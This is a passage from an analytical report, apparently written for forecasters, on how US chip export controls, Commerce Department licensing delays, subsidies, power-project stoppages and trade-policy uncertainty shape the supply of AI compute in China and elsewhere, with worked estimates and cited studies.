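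By this measure, an H200 and an H100 are identical, which understates the H200's value for running models that need a lot of memory. The same correction would apply to China and everyone else, so it would change the size of the estimates more than their direction.

### When a ban moves chips and when it reduces output

The stockpile consists of finished chips. For chips not yet made, a ban frees the materials and factory time they would have used. Nvidia will use these for other products if buyers elsewhere are waiting; otherwise, the factory will make less.

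In both cases, world supply changes by *B*(*rk* − 1). Here *B* is the blocked sales in H100-equivalents, *r* is the share of the freed materials that goes into AI chips for other buyers, and *k* is the compute, in H100-equivalents, that those chips get from the materials needed for one blocked H100-equivalent. If all the freed materials go into chips for other buyers (*r* = 1) and those chips are equally efficient (*k* = 1), the change is zero and the ban only moves compute between countries.

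The other chips are often more efficient. High-bandwidth memory is currently the scarcest input. An H200 uses six stacks of it and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same type, but the B200 does about 2.5 times as much work. The memory for one H200 would therefore yield about 1.9 H100-equivalents if Nvidia put it into B200s. With *k* at 1.9, blocking new H200s raises total compute if other buyers take more than about 53% of the freed memory. The ratio for the H20 is around eight, but the H20 used an older type of memory, so the gain would come only after memory makers switched their production lines.

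The January rule tries to prevent the opposite transfer, in which sales to China take chips from American customers. But it protects only customers buying "for end use in the United States". If Nvidia built new H200s for China during the shortage, buyers in Europe, India or the Gulf could have to wait longer, and the rule would allow it.

Total output can still fall if a ban comes after chips have been built for one market. Nvidia had already built H20s to meet the export limit for China, and few buyers elsewhere wanted them. It sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China, a small part of the business it had lost, and wrote down much of the rest. The drop in output is largest in the first months after a sudden ban and shrinks as Nvidia changes its orders. It would be close to zero for a ban announced a year ahead.

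AI chip output also falls when a control restricts an input that every AI chip needs. If BIS refused Samsung or SK Hynix the annual licences for their Chinese plants, there would be less memory for phones and servers, and some of that demand would shift to the factories that make memory for AI. A Chinese rare-earth embargo that slowed the makers of chip tools would also reduce output.

Weak demand is the third route. In a slump, no other buyers are waiting for the freed chips, so *r* drops towards zero and Nvidia responds to blocked sales to China by ordering fewer chips from its factories. Forecasts for 2027 can mostly ignore this because TSMC expects a tighter market than in 2026, but forecasts for 2029 should include some chance of a slump.

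Moving chips between countries also takes time. Chips headed for Malaysia need a new buyer with a building, power and cooling, so moving an order may take a quarter or two. But if the November rule forces Chinese tenants out of a Malaysian data centre, the machines are already running and the owner can rent them to someone else within weeks. The rule may therefore shift existing compute faster than new compute.

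### Whether loosening slows China's own chip industry

Supporters of sales argue that every Nvidia chip in China takes a sale from Huawei and keeps Chinese engineers writing software for American hardware. They say a ban gives Huawei a guaranteed market and the revenue to improve its next generation of chips. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made this case for years, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

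Opponents reply that China will replace American chips as soon as it can, even if Washington allows sales in the meantime. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales ease China's shortage of compute in the short run but don't change its push for self-sufficiency. They cite reports that Beijing approved some foreign chips only for companies that also bought domestic ones, in a 70:30 ratio. They add that strict licence conditions may push China towards its own chips, because governments dislike having a rival inspect their data centres.

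The two sides disagree about whether an imported chip displaces a Chinese one. That can happen only if Chinese chipmakers have chips they can't sell, but prices are so high that Huawei can probably sell everything it makes, with or without competition from Nvidia. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Tang and Tran's figures imply that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million comparable chips in 2026.

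Beijing also reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). That policy would protect Huawei from competition in inference chips even if Washington approved every license application.

The software argument is stronger. The very large RTX Pro 5500 order suggests that China's largest AI companies would still rather buy a weaker Nvidia card than do without, and each such purchase keeps their engineers on Nvidia's software. But engineers' software habits take years to affect chip production. For a forecast of one or two years, the best estimate is that H200 policy directly raises or lowers China's compute and has close to no effect on Chinese chip production. Over five years, it could raise or lower that production, but controls on lithography machines and memory probably matter more than chip sales because they limit how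 many chips Chinese factories can make. If Huawei began to pile up unsold chips while Nvidia's were on sale, Huang's argument would deserve much more weight.

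## Judging whether agencies can carry out the policy

A licence rule sets the sales for which companies may seek approval. The number of chips shipped in a quarter also depends on how many officials review the applications, how long they take, and who can overrule them. Supply can therefore be erratic even when the rule stays the same. Around 5 February 2025, BIS paused many licence reviews while the new administration reconsidered its policy, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). By the end of May, it had lifted and reinstated the pause several times. No regulation changed, so a count of rules and reversals would miss these pauses.

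### Staff and vacancies

Congress increased BIS's funded positions from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO also found that BIS had not planned its workforce as a whole since 2016. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should do so, then told GAO in December 2025 that it would not respond further.

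Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation, carried by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that BIS had lost 101 people, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, which implies a drop from about 530 to 430. Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and handles licences, lost nearly a fifth of its 218 staff, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of its 12 most senior posts changed hands, and an office that worked with allies on export controls was empty.

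New hiring may not shorten the licence queue. BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money pays for enforcement posts. Some enforcement staff were also doing other work. International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had moved agents who enforce the chip controls to a personal security detail. The Commerce Department confirmed temporary assignments, citing credible threats.

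The queue also depends on who must approve each application. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and earlier heads of the bureau rarely looked at individual applications. Several people told Bloomberg that the bureau's current head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on the power to block nearly any licence, and that Lutnick often demanded to make the final decision. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

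### Licence processing times

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. It averaged 38 days on 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Maritime Professional. Its *Annual Report to Congress* gives averages of 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications.

Twenty-two of the 24 extra days between 2023 and 2025 had already appeared in 2024, before the administration took office. Its critics usually compare 2025 with 2023, which includes that earlier increase. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made this comparison in a July letter to Lutnick and Kessler, as did Zheng (2026) in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey for the US-China Business Council. Warren's letter also cites a 20% loss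 of staff, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department.

BIS may have lost capacity in 2025 even though its average processing time stayed flat. Applications fell by 15% that year, according to Bloomberg's source, so a fully staffed agency should have processed them faster. A 43-day government shutdown explains part of why BIS didn't.

The official average also covers only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose it decides 90 applications in 40 days each and leaves ten untouched for a year. The published average is 40 days, although the average wait for all 100 is at least 72. When officials clear the ten, the published average jumps even though the service is improving. A better measure would be the share of each month's applications that BIS decides within 90 days, but BIS does not publish this.

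Surveys of exporters do include applications that are still pending. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 companies in early 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies that mainly export to China and 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven companies. In Zheng's survey of 31 companies in July, 31% had licences pending for one to two years.

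Trade groups that want faster licensing distributed both surveys, and companies with complaints were more likely to answer. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's own data, licensing took 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025. For AI chips going anywhere but China, 62 days is therefore probably too low and 180 too high.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main reason for caution |
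|---|---|---|---|
| BIS staff | About 530 in 2024 | About 430 in April 2026 | New posts are mostly in enforcement |
| Applications processed | 37,943 in fiscal 2023 | About 30,500 in 2025 | Companies also applied less |
| Average processing time | 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 in 2024 | 62 days in 2025 | Excludes pending applications |
| Additions to the Entity List | 465 in 2023 | 142 in 2025 | The truce with China may have stopped them |

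The last row may reflect a choice more than a staff shortage. Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, although the same letter mentions four additions in 2026, apparently mistaking four published notices for additions. The additions stopped just before Trump and Xi agreed their truce in late October. Reuters reported in June 2026 that BIS was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If the truce is the reason, additions could resume within days of its collapse, whereas a staff shortage would take a year or more to fix.

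The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If BIS takes the average 62 days to process an application, an operator would have to apply by 17 December. If it takes 180 days, even an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect would not get a licence until mid-May. A forecaster who expects the rule to bind in February is therefore assuming that BIS will refuse these operators or fail to answer them in time.

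### Who writes the rules, and who overrules them

The H200 case shows that the same agency can be both slow and fast. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 exports to China. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that two of The Information's three unnamed sources described Kessler telling staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. BIS said, when asked about the licences, that it was following its January rule. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Huamani and Rugaber, and the Pentagon links both companies to the Chinese military.

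Meanwhile, exporters of other goods told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders. So the average wait is a poor guide to how long approval will take for a product that the president has promised to let through. A forecaster should check for political backing first and use the average only where there is none.

Sellers can also be unsure which rule applies. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad from one part of the regulations to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 without replacing it, chip distributors began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too, according to Tech Times. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. BIS answered two days later that the requirement had applied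 continuously since November 2023.

Companies that had sold chips under the other reading may now be liable for those sales. Tech Times puts the period of doubt at 18 months, but only about a year had passed since BIS stopped enforcing the rule. During that year, the number of chips that reached Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore depended partly on how cautious each seller's lawyers were. Officials also abandoned rules and guidance that would have settled such questions. By April 2026 Commerce had withdrawn a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule, and Warren's letter cites a June Politico report that the department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers.

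The disagreement inside the government became public in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Formally, a majority of the committee that controls the list can add a company, and State, War and sometimes the Treasury have seats. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it can delay a listing that most other members want. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber 2026) cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

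Within days of Bessent's interview, BIS released the remote-access rule, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Commerce had been holding back, so anyone following only that department would not have expected a rule. Bessent's remarks therefore now deserve at least as much weight as Lutnick's in forecasts of new chip rules. This may not last, as Trump said on 20 November that he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick. Commerce still issues the licences, so it will decide how strictly to apply the new rule, even though it did not write it.

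### Turning a delay into lost compute

A licence delay postpones the use of chips, so the computing they would have done during the delay is lost. For a single batch, the loss is the number of chips multiplied by the extra wait. For a steady flow, compute in use is lower by the monthly flow multiplied by the extra months of waiting, for as long as the longer wait lasts.

When compute is growing quickly, the delay is easier to treat as a shift in the whole schedule. If a country buys all its chips under licence and its compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, lengthening the wait by *d* days lowers its compute on any date by a fraction 1 − *g*^(−*d*/365). With 2.5-fold annual growth, an increase in the wait from 38 days to 76 lowers its compute by about 9%.

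For example, Nvidia said that review and licensing for H200 sales to China took more than half a year, or about 183 days. An ordinary review in 2024 took 60 days, so the extra wait was about 123 days, or four months. The relevant chips are the roughly 85,000 that Chinese customers had bought by late October, because Beijing kept out most of the chips that BIS approved.

The loss is therefore 85,000 H100-equivalents × 4 months, or 340,000 H100-equivalent-months. Measured against its stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, China had about 4% less compute during those four months, or 1.4% less averaged over a year.

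The 340,000 figure is an upper limit. If Beijing would have refused the chips until August anyway, the licence delay did not reduce China's supply. If the normal wait is taken to be the 135 days that CSIS's other exporters reported, the extra wait falls to 48 days and the loss to about 134,000. Part of the wait also came from checking the rule's conditions, which BIS would have had to do at any level of staffing, so a weak agency does not account for the whole loss.

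### Chip subsidies and fab schedules

Delays in subsidies take much longer to affect the supply of compute. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave Commerce $39 billion to support chip factories, and its CHIPS Program Office pays companies as they reach agreed milestones. In early March 2025 the office lost about 60 of its roughly 140 staff through dismissals and voluntary resignations. On 31 March Trump placed it under a new body, the US Investment Accelerator, and told it to negotiate better deals. In June Lutnick told senators that Commerce was renegotiating awards that had seemed too generous.

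The largest change was at Intel, where the government agreed in August 2025 to take about 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Grants that Commerce had awarded but not yet paid supplied $5.7 billion, and the rest came from a programme for making secure military chips. The new terms removed Intel's project milestones, so it received the $5.7 billion sooner. The deal made Intel's funding more certain, but the government gave up its main way to hold the company to a construction schedule.

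Some fabs were delayed and others moved up, and the staff cuts explain little of either. On 28 February 2025, days before the cuts, Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio fab, once planned for 2025, to 2030 or 2031. It said it was matching construction to demand. Micron delayed its first New York fab to 2030 but moved one in Idaho up to 2027. TSMC moved production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because customers wanted the chips. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, had slipped from 2024 to 2026 before the administration changed, partly because it lacked customers.

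Companies with customers built faster while the subsidy office shrank, and companies without customers slowed down. New fabs also take so long to build that even a badly run office can hardly change the number of AI chips before about 2029. For longer forecasts, company announcements are a better guide than grant payments.

### Sites and power

On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million, and to offer federal land for them. The order can help projects that are on federal land or have wetlands on the site. Most data centres are on private land, where builders mainly need local zoning approval, a state air permit and a grid connection, so a forecaster should not assume the order shortens every project's schedule by the length of a federal review.

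The same administration has stopped work on power projects. All of the cases below are offshore wind farms that were already under construction.

| Wind farm | Capacity | Work stopped | Work allowed again | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind, New York | 810 MW | 16 Apr 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 33 days |
| Revolution Wind, Rhode Island and Connecticut | 704 MW | 22 Aug 2025 | 22 Sep 2025 | 31 days |
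| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | 2,600 MW | 22 Dec 2025 | 16 Jan 2026 | 25 days |
| Sunrise Wind, New York | 924 MW | 22 Dec 2025 | 2 Feb 2026 | 42 days |

The Interior Department lifted the first order after talks with New York's governor, and federal judges blocked the others. The December order also stopped Empire Wind and Revolution Wind a second time, for about three weeks each. A stop order can delay a project's completion by longer than the order lasts, because the ships that install turbines are booked for fixed dates and some tasks have to wait for good weather.

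The effect on compute is indirect, because few data centres wait for a particular wind farm. Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind will feed the grid that serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, so a 25-day stoppage mostly makes power a little scarcer and more expensive for everyone on that grid. The larger harm may fall on projects that nobody has started, which stop-work dates can't measure. Lenders now have to consider that the government may halt a project that is 80% complete, as it did with Revolution Wind.

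### Delays that would have happened anyway

Demand has outgrown capacity in most of these queues, so a forecaster who blames policy for the whole wait will overestimate how much a policy change would shorten it. Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia, was already warning in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years for a connection. Gas turbine makers have orders for several years ahead. BIS's workload had grown before 2025 because of new controls on China and Russia and because the State Department had handed over responsibility for some firearms, Export Compliance Daily reported, citing the GAO audit.

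The start date of a delay helps show whether workload or a political decision caused it. Most of the rise in BIS's average processing time came before January 2025, which suggests workload, while the pauses in spring 2025 came from political decisions. Comparing affected cases with cases the policy did not touch also helps. CSIS found a gap of 75 days between companies that mainly export to China and other companies. This is a rough upper estimate of the delay the China policy added, because applications for China are also harder to review. The remaining 135 days would probably outlast a change of policy, and only more licensing officers or fewer applications would shorten them.

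## Allowing for firms that stockpile, wait or move production

Companies respond to policies before they take effect, and sometimes to policies that never take effect. A buyer who expects a ban orders early, a builder who fears a tariff may postpone a project, and a manufacturer who expects tariffs to last may move a factory. These responses distort the data forecasters use to estimate a policy's effect, and some also change the supply of compute directly.

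### Why uncertainty can delay a project

A company can't get its money back after building a factory. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (a working paper, published in a journal in 1983), showed that a project can therefore be worth more than it costs and still not be worth starting yet, because the company may learn something while it waits that changes its mind. It should build now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will show building was a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

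Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130 without a tariff or 90 with one, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now is worth 10 on average. A company that waits a year can build only if there is no tariff, which earns it 30 half the time, or 15 on average. But if losing customers and income during the delay reduces the return by a share *c*, waiting is worth 0.5 × (130 × (1 − *c*) − 100), or 15 − 65*c*. Waiting is then the better choice only if *c* is below about 7.7%.

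The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Building now | Waiting a year | Waiting pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 15 − 65*c* | 7.7% |
| The bad case returns 74, not 90 | 2 | 15 − 65*c* | 20% |
| One chance in five that the government decides within the year | 10 | 11 − 101*c* | 1% |
| The tariff spares equipment imported before it starts | 30 | 15 − 65*c* | Waiting never pays |

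The third row follows from Bernanke's passing remark that firms have no reason to wait if uncertainty will not shrink soon. A threat with a date should therefore delay more projects than one without. The truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, so a company that depends on it loses little by waiting five weeks. The second phase of the semiconductor tariff has no date, so a company could wait years for it.

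Most threats of tariffs on servers fall in the last row. A company that imports its servers before the tariff starts doesn't pay it on them, so the threat is a reason to hurry. A threat to a project's future income is a reason to wait. An operator in Malaysia that hopes to rent chips to Chinese companies would still lose those tenants if Washington tightened the remote-access rule after the data centre opened. A forecaster should first ask whether building early would avoid the policy's effects.

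*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that the value of waiting can be large. It simulated projects whose costs and benefits keep fluctuating, and found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed this work into a general theory of investment.

*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) estimated how long such delays last. In its model, firms invest when business is good enough, sell equipment when it is bad enough, and do nothing in between. Greater uncertainty widens the range in which they do nothing. Bloom also examined 17 jumps in US stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After these jumps, industrial production fell about 1% within four months and rebounded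 from the seventh month, as firms caught up on postponed plans.

If AI companies behaved this way, a burst of uncertainty would cause a temporary shortfall in compute that later orders would mostly make up. But most of Bloom's shocks passed quickly, while uncertainty over trade policy has lasted two years. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999) shows that, in theory, greater uncertainty can reduce a firm's capital in the long run but can also increase it, because a firm that cannot sell its equipment is left with too much after a slump.

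### Counting words to measure uncertainty

Economists cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they count how often newspapers write about it. The *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, by Baker, Bloom and Davis, includes a monthly trade-policy series based on more than 2,000 US newspapers. The series rose from 195 in October 2024 to 1,402 in November, when Trump won the election, and 2,584 in February 2025. Uncertainty rose in November without any volatility in tariffs, which had not changed. In September 2026 the series stood at 1,401, still about seven times its level before the election.

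The Trade Policy Uncertainty (TPU) index measures the share of articles in seven large newspapers that contain both a trade-policy term, such as "tariff", and an uncertainty term, such as "risk". It goes back to 1960, and a value of 100 means 1% of articles. Liu and Wu report in *Economic Impacts of Trade Policy Uncertainty in the U.S.-China Trade War* that the index reached a record 1,151 in April 2025, which means that more than one article in nine contained both kinds of term.

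Many of those articles were about something else. *From text to trouble* (Schröder, 2025), an analysis for the European Central Bank, cites a Reuters report on the US strike on Iran that mentioned tariffs only as background. When Schröder removed the movements that the TPU index shares with other measures, including geopolitical risk, swings in stock and oil prices, and the actual tariff rate, the 2025 spikes shrank to a fifth of their height. This correction may go too far. Tariff announcements caused some of the stock-market swings in 2025, so removing the shared movements also removes some genuine uncertainty about trade.

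The choice of index matters too. The same three economists' *Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* fell from 446 in March 2026 to 242 in July, when the American trade series was still at 1,245. None of these indices is ideal for chips. The TPU index's search terms cover tariffs, import duties and dumping but not export controls, so doubts about an H20 licence would hardly affect it.

### How much investment uncertainty has cost

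The best-known estimates come from *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty* (2019), by Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. They searched the transcripts of companies' earnings calls for the same kinds of words and compared 1,482 firms in farming, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018. A year after a typical firm began to worry about trade policy, its capital stock was about 2% smaller than that of a similar firm that did not. The share of firms with such worries rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.2% in 2018. From these figures, they calculated that uncertainty cut US business investment by about 1%. A separate statistical model of the whole economy, using data from 1960 to 2018, gave a fall of 1% to 2%.

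Firms might blame trade policy when business is bad for other reasons, but the result held when the economists dropped their measures of firms' prospects from the comparison. The industries that paid new tariffs in 2018 did not invest measurably less once the economists accounted for uncertainty. Liu and Wu conclude more broadly that uncertainty does more harm than tariffs. That may be true of 2018, when tariffs rose modestly, but it is a weak guide to 2025, when they rose much further.

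The 2% figure is best applied to AI chips as a fall in investment, because AI chips are so much newer than most capital. An ordinary manufacturer adds only about a tenth to its capital each year, so a stock 2% smaller means that it cut a year's investment by about a fifth. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, cutting a year's chip purchases by a fifth would leave AI companies' stock 12% smaller at the end of the year than it would otherwise have been, a delay of about seven weeks. Applying the 2% directly to the stock of chips would give a delay of only eight days.

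The 2018 results also can't simply be scaled up to 2025. *Does Trade Policy Uncertainty Affect Global Economic Activity?* (Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the rise in uncertainty in early 2018 had lowered world GDP by about 0.8% a year later. The index rose far more in 2025, and Schröder notes that standard models imply implausibly large losses from a rise of that size. With the corrected index, Schröder estimates a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of GDP by the end of 2027, both in the United States and elsewhere.

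The clearest evidence on the effect of uncertainty comes from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which ended a threat of higher tariffs but hardly changed the tariffs themselves. Through the 1990s, Congress had voted every year on whether to end China's normal trade status. If it had done so in 2000, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from 4% to 31%. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) compared thousands of products and found that exports grew faster where the threatened tariff had been higher. It attributes over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005 to the end of the threat.

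Handley and Limão found the effect only in industries where companies have to spend heavily before they can export, as the theory predicts. It did not appear in China's exports of the same products to other countries, so a general Chinese boom is an unlikely explanation. Reduced uncertainty is only part of the cause, because the agreement also locked in a low tariff, which lowered the average tariff that exporters expected. This implies that a temporary exemption for chips gives companies less reason to build than a permanent one at the same rate.

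Export controls have hurt American suppliers without clearly reducing their investment. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matched 732 Chinese organisations on US control lists with records of who supplies whom, then compared their American suppliers with similar firms in the same industry. Affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5%, a total loss of $130 billion, or $857 million for the average supplier. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

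Affected suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared the goods would be passed on to listed firms. In the three years after a listing, they did not find new customers at home or in allied countries. Blocked chips may therefore not always find another buyer, although most of the suppliers in the study were not selling into a shortage like today's. The listed Chinese firms signed up new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign firms that the controls did not cover. A forecast that leaves out this response will overstate China's losses.

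The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group that campaigns for predictable trade rules, paid the consultancy Oxford Economics for the largest recent estimate, which covers 2025. ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* (2026) reports that uncertainty reduced business investment by $202 billion across ten economies (counting four European countries as one), including $74 billion in the United States. Canada and Mexico lost the most relative to their size, at 6.8% and 5.3%. The consultants' forecasts for 2026 ranged from a further loss of $380 billion to a gain of $252 billion.

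Oxford Economics' *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026) describes the $202 billion as "lost or delayed" investment. Delayed projects still get built, so a forecaster who permanently subtracts the whole amount would overstate the damage. The method also applies the historical link between uncertainty and investment to each economy as a whole. ICC says an AI boom "partly masked" the loss in the United States, which suggests the historical link did not hold for AI companies.

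### What happened to the predictions of April 2025

Trump's general tariff of 2 April 2025 led many analysts to predict that AI spending would slow. *Here's why tariff shock could hit AI's data center boom* (Goldman, Fortune, 7 April 2025) quoted Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, who predicted that uncertainty would freeze most investment in AI data centres for a time. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thought that companies that rely on junk bonds, such as the cloud firm CoreWeave, might lose all access to credit. Daniel Newman of The Futurum Group disagreed, citing a chief executive who called the build-out "basically tariff-proof".

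Axios' *Why tariffs are kryptonite to the AI business* said that an AI slowdown or even a crash had become much more likely, but that the largest companies had enough cash to get through one. In *Tariff Armageddon?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) estimated that the tariffs would add less than 2% to the total cost of running a GPU cloud. They worried instead that higher interest rates and tighter credit would cause a short-term slowdown.

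The slowdown did not come, and CoreWeave sold $2 billion of bonds in May. Early in 2025, Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion on capex that year, Amazon about $100 billion and Meta $60–65 billion. According to their results, they spent about $91 billion, $130 billion and $72 billion, roughly a quarter more in total than planned. Some of the extra spending paid for higher prices, and Meta gave the rising cost of hardware as one reason when it raised its forecast on 30 April. But the world's stock of AI compute also tripled that year, so higher prices explain only part of the increase.

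These results don't test every prediction fairly. On 9 April Trump paused the higher country rates for most of the world, and on 11 April the government exempted servers, so nobody found out what the original tariffs would have done to data centres. Bickley's prediction was tested fairly because it concerned uncertainty, which stayed near record levels while investment grew. Patel and colleagues were right about the small direct cost but wrong about credit.

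### Why AI spending kept rising

One explanation is that the exemption removed most of the cost companies would otherwise have feared. Uncertainty remained because officials kept saying that a chip tariff was coming. But a temporary exemption gives companies a reason to import before the tariff starts, as in the table's last row. The exemption therefore explains why uncertainty did not slow server purchases and may have sped them up. It explains less about buildings and power equipment, which companies kept buying even though the government taxed them.

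The high cost of delay is probably more important. Suppose a data centre's chips earn the same amount in each of five years, until newer chips make them obsolete on a fixed date. A year's delay loses a fifth of the return. In practice it loses more, because rents are highest when the chips are new and scarce. In the worked example, waiting is then worthwhile only if the bad case loses at least 26 for every 100 spent.

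CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff without exemptions would raise costs by 15.6%, which is not nearly that bad. A project that costs 100 and returns 130 would still be profitable. Even a project that returns only 112 would lose 3.6, and half of that is much less than the cost of a year's delay. By this reasoning, no plausible chip tariff would have persuaded a developer with customers waiting to hold off.

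Cash also mattered, since the hyperscalers did not need lenders' approval. This fits Axios's concession about the largest companies, but cash can't be the whole explanation, because CoreWeave borrowed heavily and kept growing. Cash will also protect the hyperscalers less in future, now that AI capex takes up most of their operating profits.

The three explanations are hard to separate because they held at the same time. The timing favours strong demand, which meant firms had more to lose by waiting, since AI imports in Waugh's data took off before there were any new tariffs to be exempt from. For 2027, while compute is scarce, a forecaster should not reduce expected purchases by hyperscalers to account for uncertainty, and should reduce those by independent developers only slightly, if at all. If the shortage ends, firms will lose little by waiting and the ordinary estimates will become relevant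 again. It would then be reasonable to start by cutting a year's purchases by about a fifth for companies that say they are worried.

Uncertainty and AI capex have both been very high since late 2024, so a simple regression on this period could show that uncertainty raises investment. Because that result would mostly reflect demand for AI, a forecaster should estimate the effect from data outside the AI boom.

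### Orders placed early

Stockpiling makes demand look strong before a measure and weak after it. Suppose a company normally buys 100 chips a quarter. It hears that a ban or tariff is coming, so it buys 150 in the last quarter before the measure starts and 50 in the next. Comparing the two quarters suggests that the measure cut sales by two-thirds. But the second quarter is only half below normal, and the two quarters together add up to the usual 200. A loss appears only if purchases stay below normal after the stockpile runs out.

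Huawei's case shows how long a stockpile can hide the effect of a ban. After the US added the company to the Entity List in May 2019, its inventories rose 73% over the year, to about 167 billion yuan, while its revenue rose 19%. BIS restricted Huawei's access to foreign-made chips in May 2020 but let factories finish orders already in production, and TSMC kept shipping to Huawei until mid-September. Huawei's revenue still grew slightly in 2020, then fell 29% in 2021, so the 2020 results alone would have suggested that the rule had little effect.

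TSMC had earned about 12% of its 2020 revenue from Huawei, yet its total revenue grew by about a quarter in dollars in 2021, because other customers wanted the capacity. Crosignani and colleagues found the opposite for the average supplier. The 2021 chip shortage probably explains the difference, and the present market is closer to that shortage than to the typical case in their study.

It is harder to tell how much companies stockpiled servers in early 2025. US imports of all goods and services grew at an annual rate of about 38% in the first quarter, as companies tried to import goods before the tariffs took effect, and shrank at an annual rate of about 29% in the second. Companies had the same reason to import servers early, while the exemption was still unclear. But exempt imports of computers did not slump afterwards and were higher by autumn. Some importers probably did buy early, but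 demand grew enough to hide it.

The H20 figures are suspect for the same reason. A tighter rule looked likely in early 2025, so Chinese buyers had reason to order ahead, and Nvidia's first-quarter shipments may have been above the normal rate. If so, a forecaster who uses that quarter as the baseline would overstate what China lost.

Forecasters can correct for stockpiling and delayed purchases by averaging purchases over several quarters before and after a measure, and by checking companies' accounts for inventories. Under a ban, the stockpile divided by monthly use gives the number of months before the shortage starts. Stored finished chips can go into a data centre immediately, which raises compute ahead of schedule, but stored memory and dies add no compute until a factory packages them.

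### Moving assembly and factories

A tariff or subsidy can also change where companies make chips and servers. The forecaster has to decide whether the policy caused a move, and whether the move changes the amount of compute or only its origin.

Most server assembly in Mexico predates the tariffs, though it can look like a response to them. Patel and colleagues report that Mexico historically supplied 75% to 80% of US server imports, and that its share fell to about two-thirds in 2023 and 2024 as Taiwan shipped more AI servers. In April 2025 they expected Mexico to gain, because the North American trade agreement treats servers and many of their parts as Mexican wherever the chips inside were made. Mexican servers faced no tariff at the time, while Taiwanese servers faced one of 32%. They also noted that Foxconn, the largest server maker, was building a $900 million plant in Mexico for Nvidia's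 GB200 systems, which it had announced in October 2024, before the US election.

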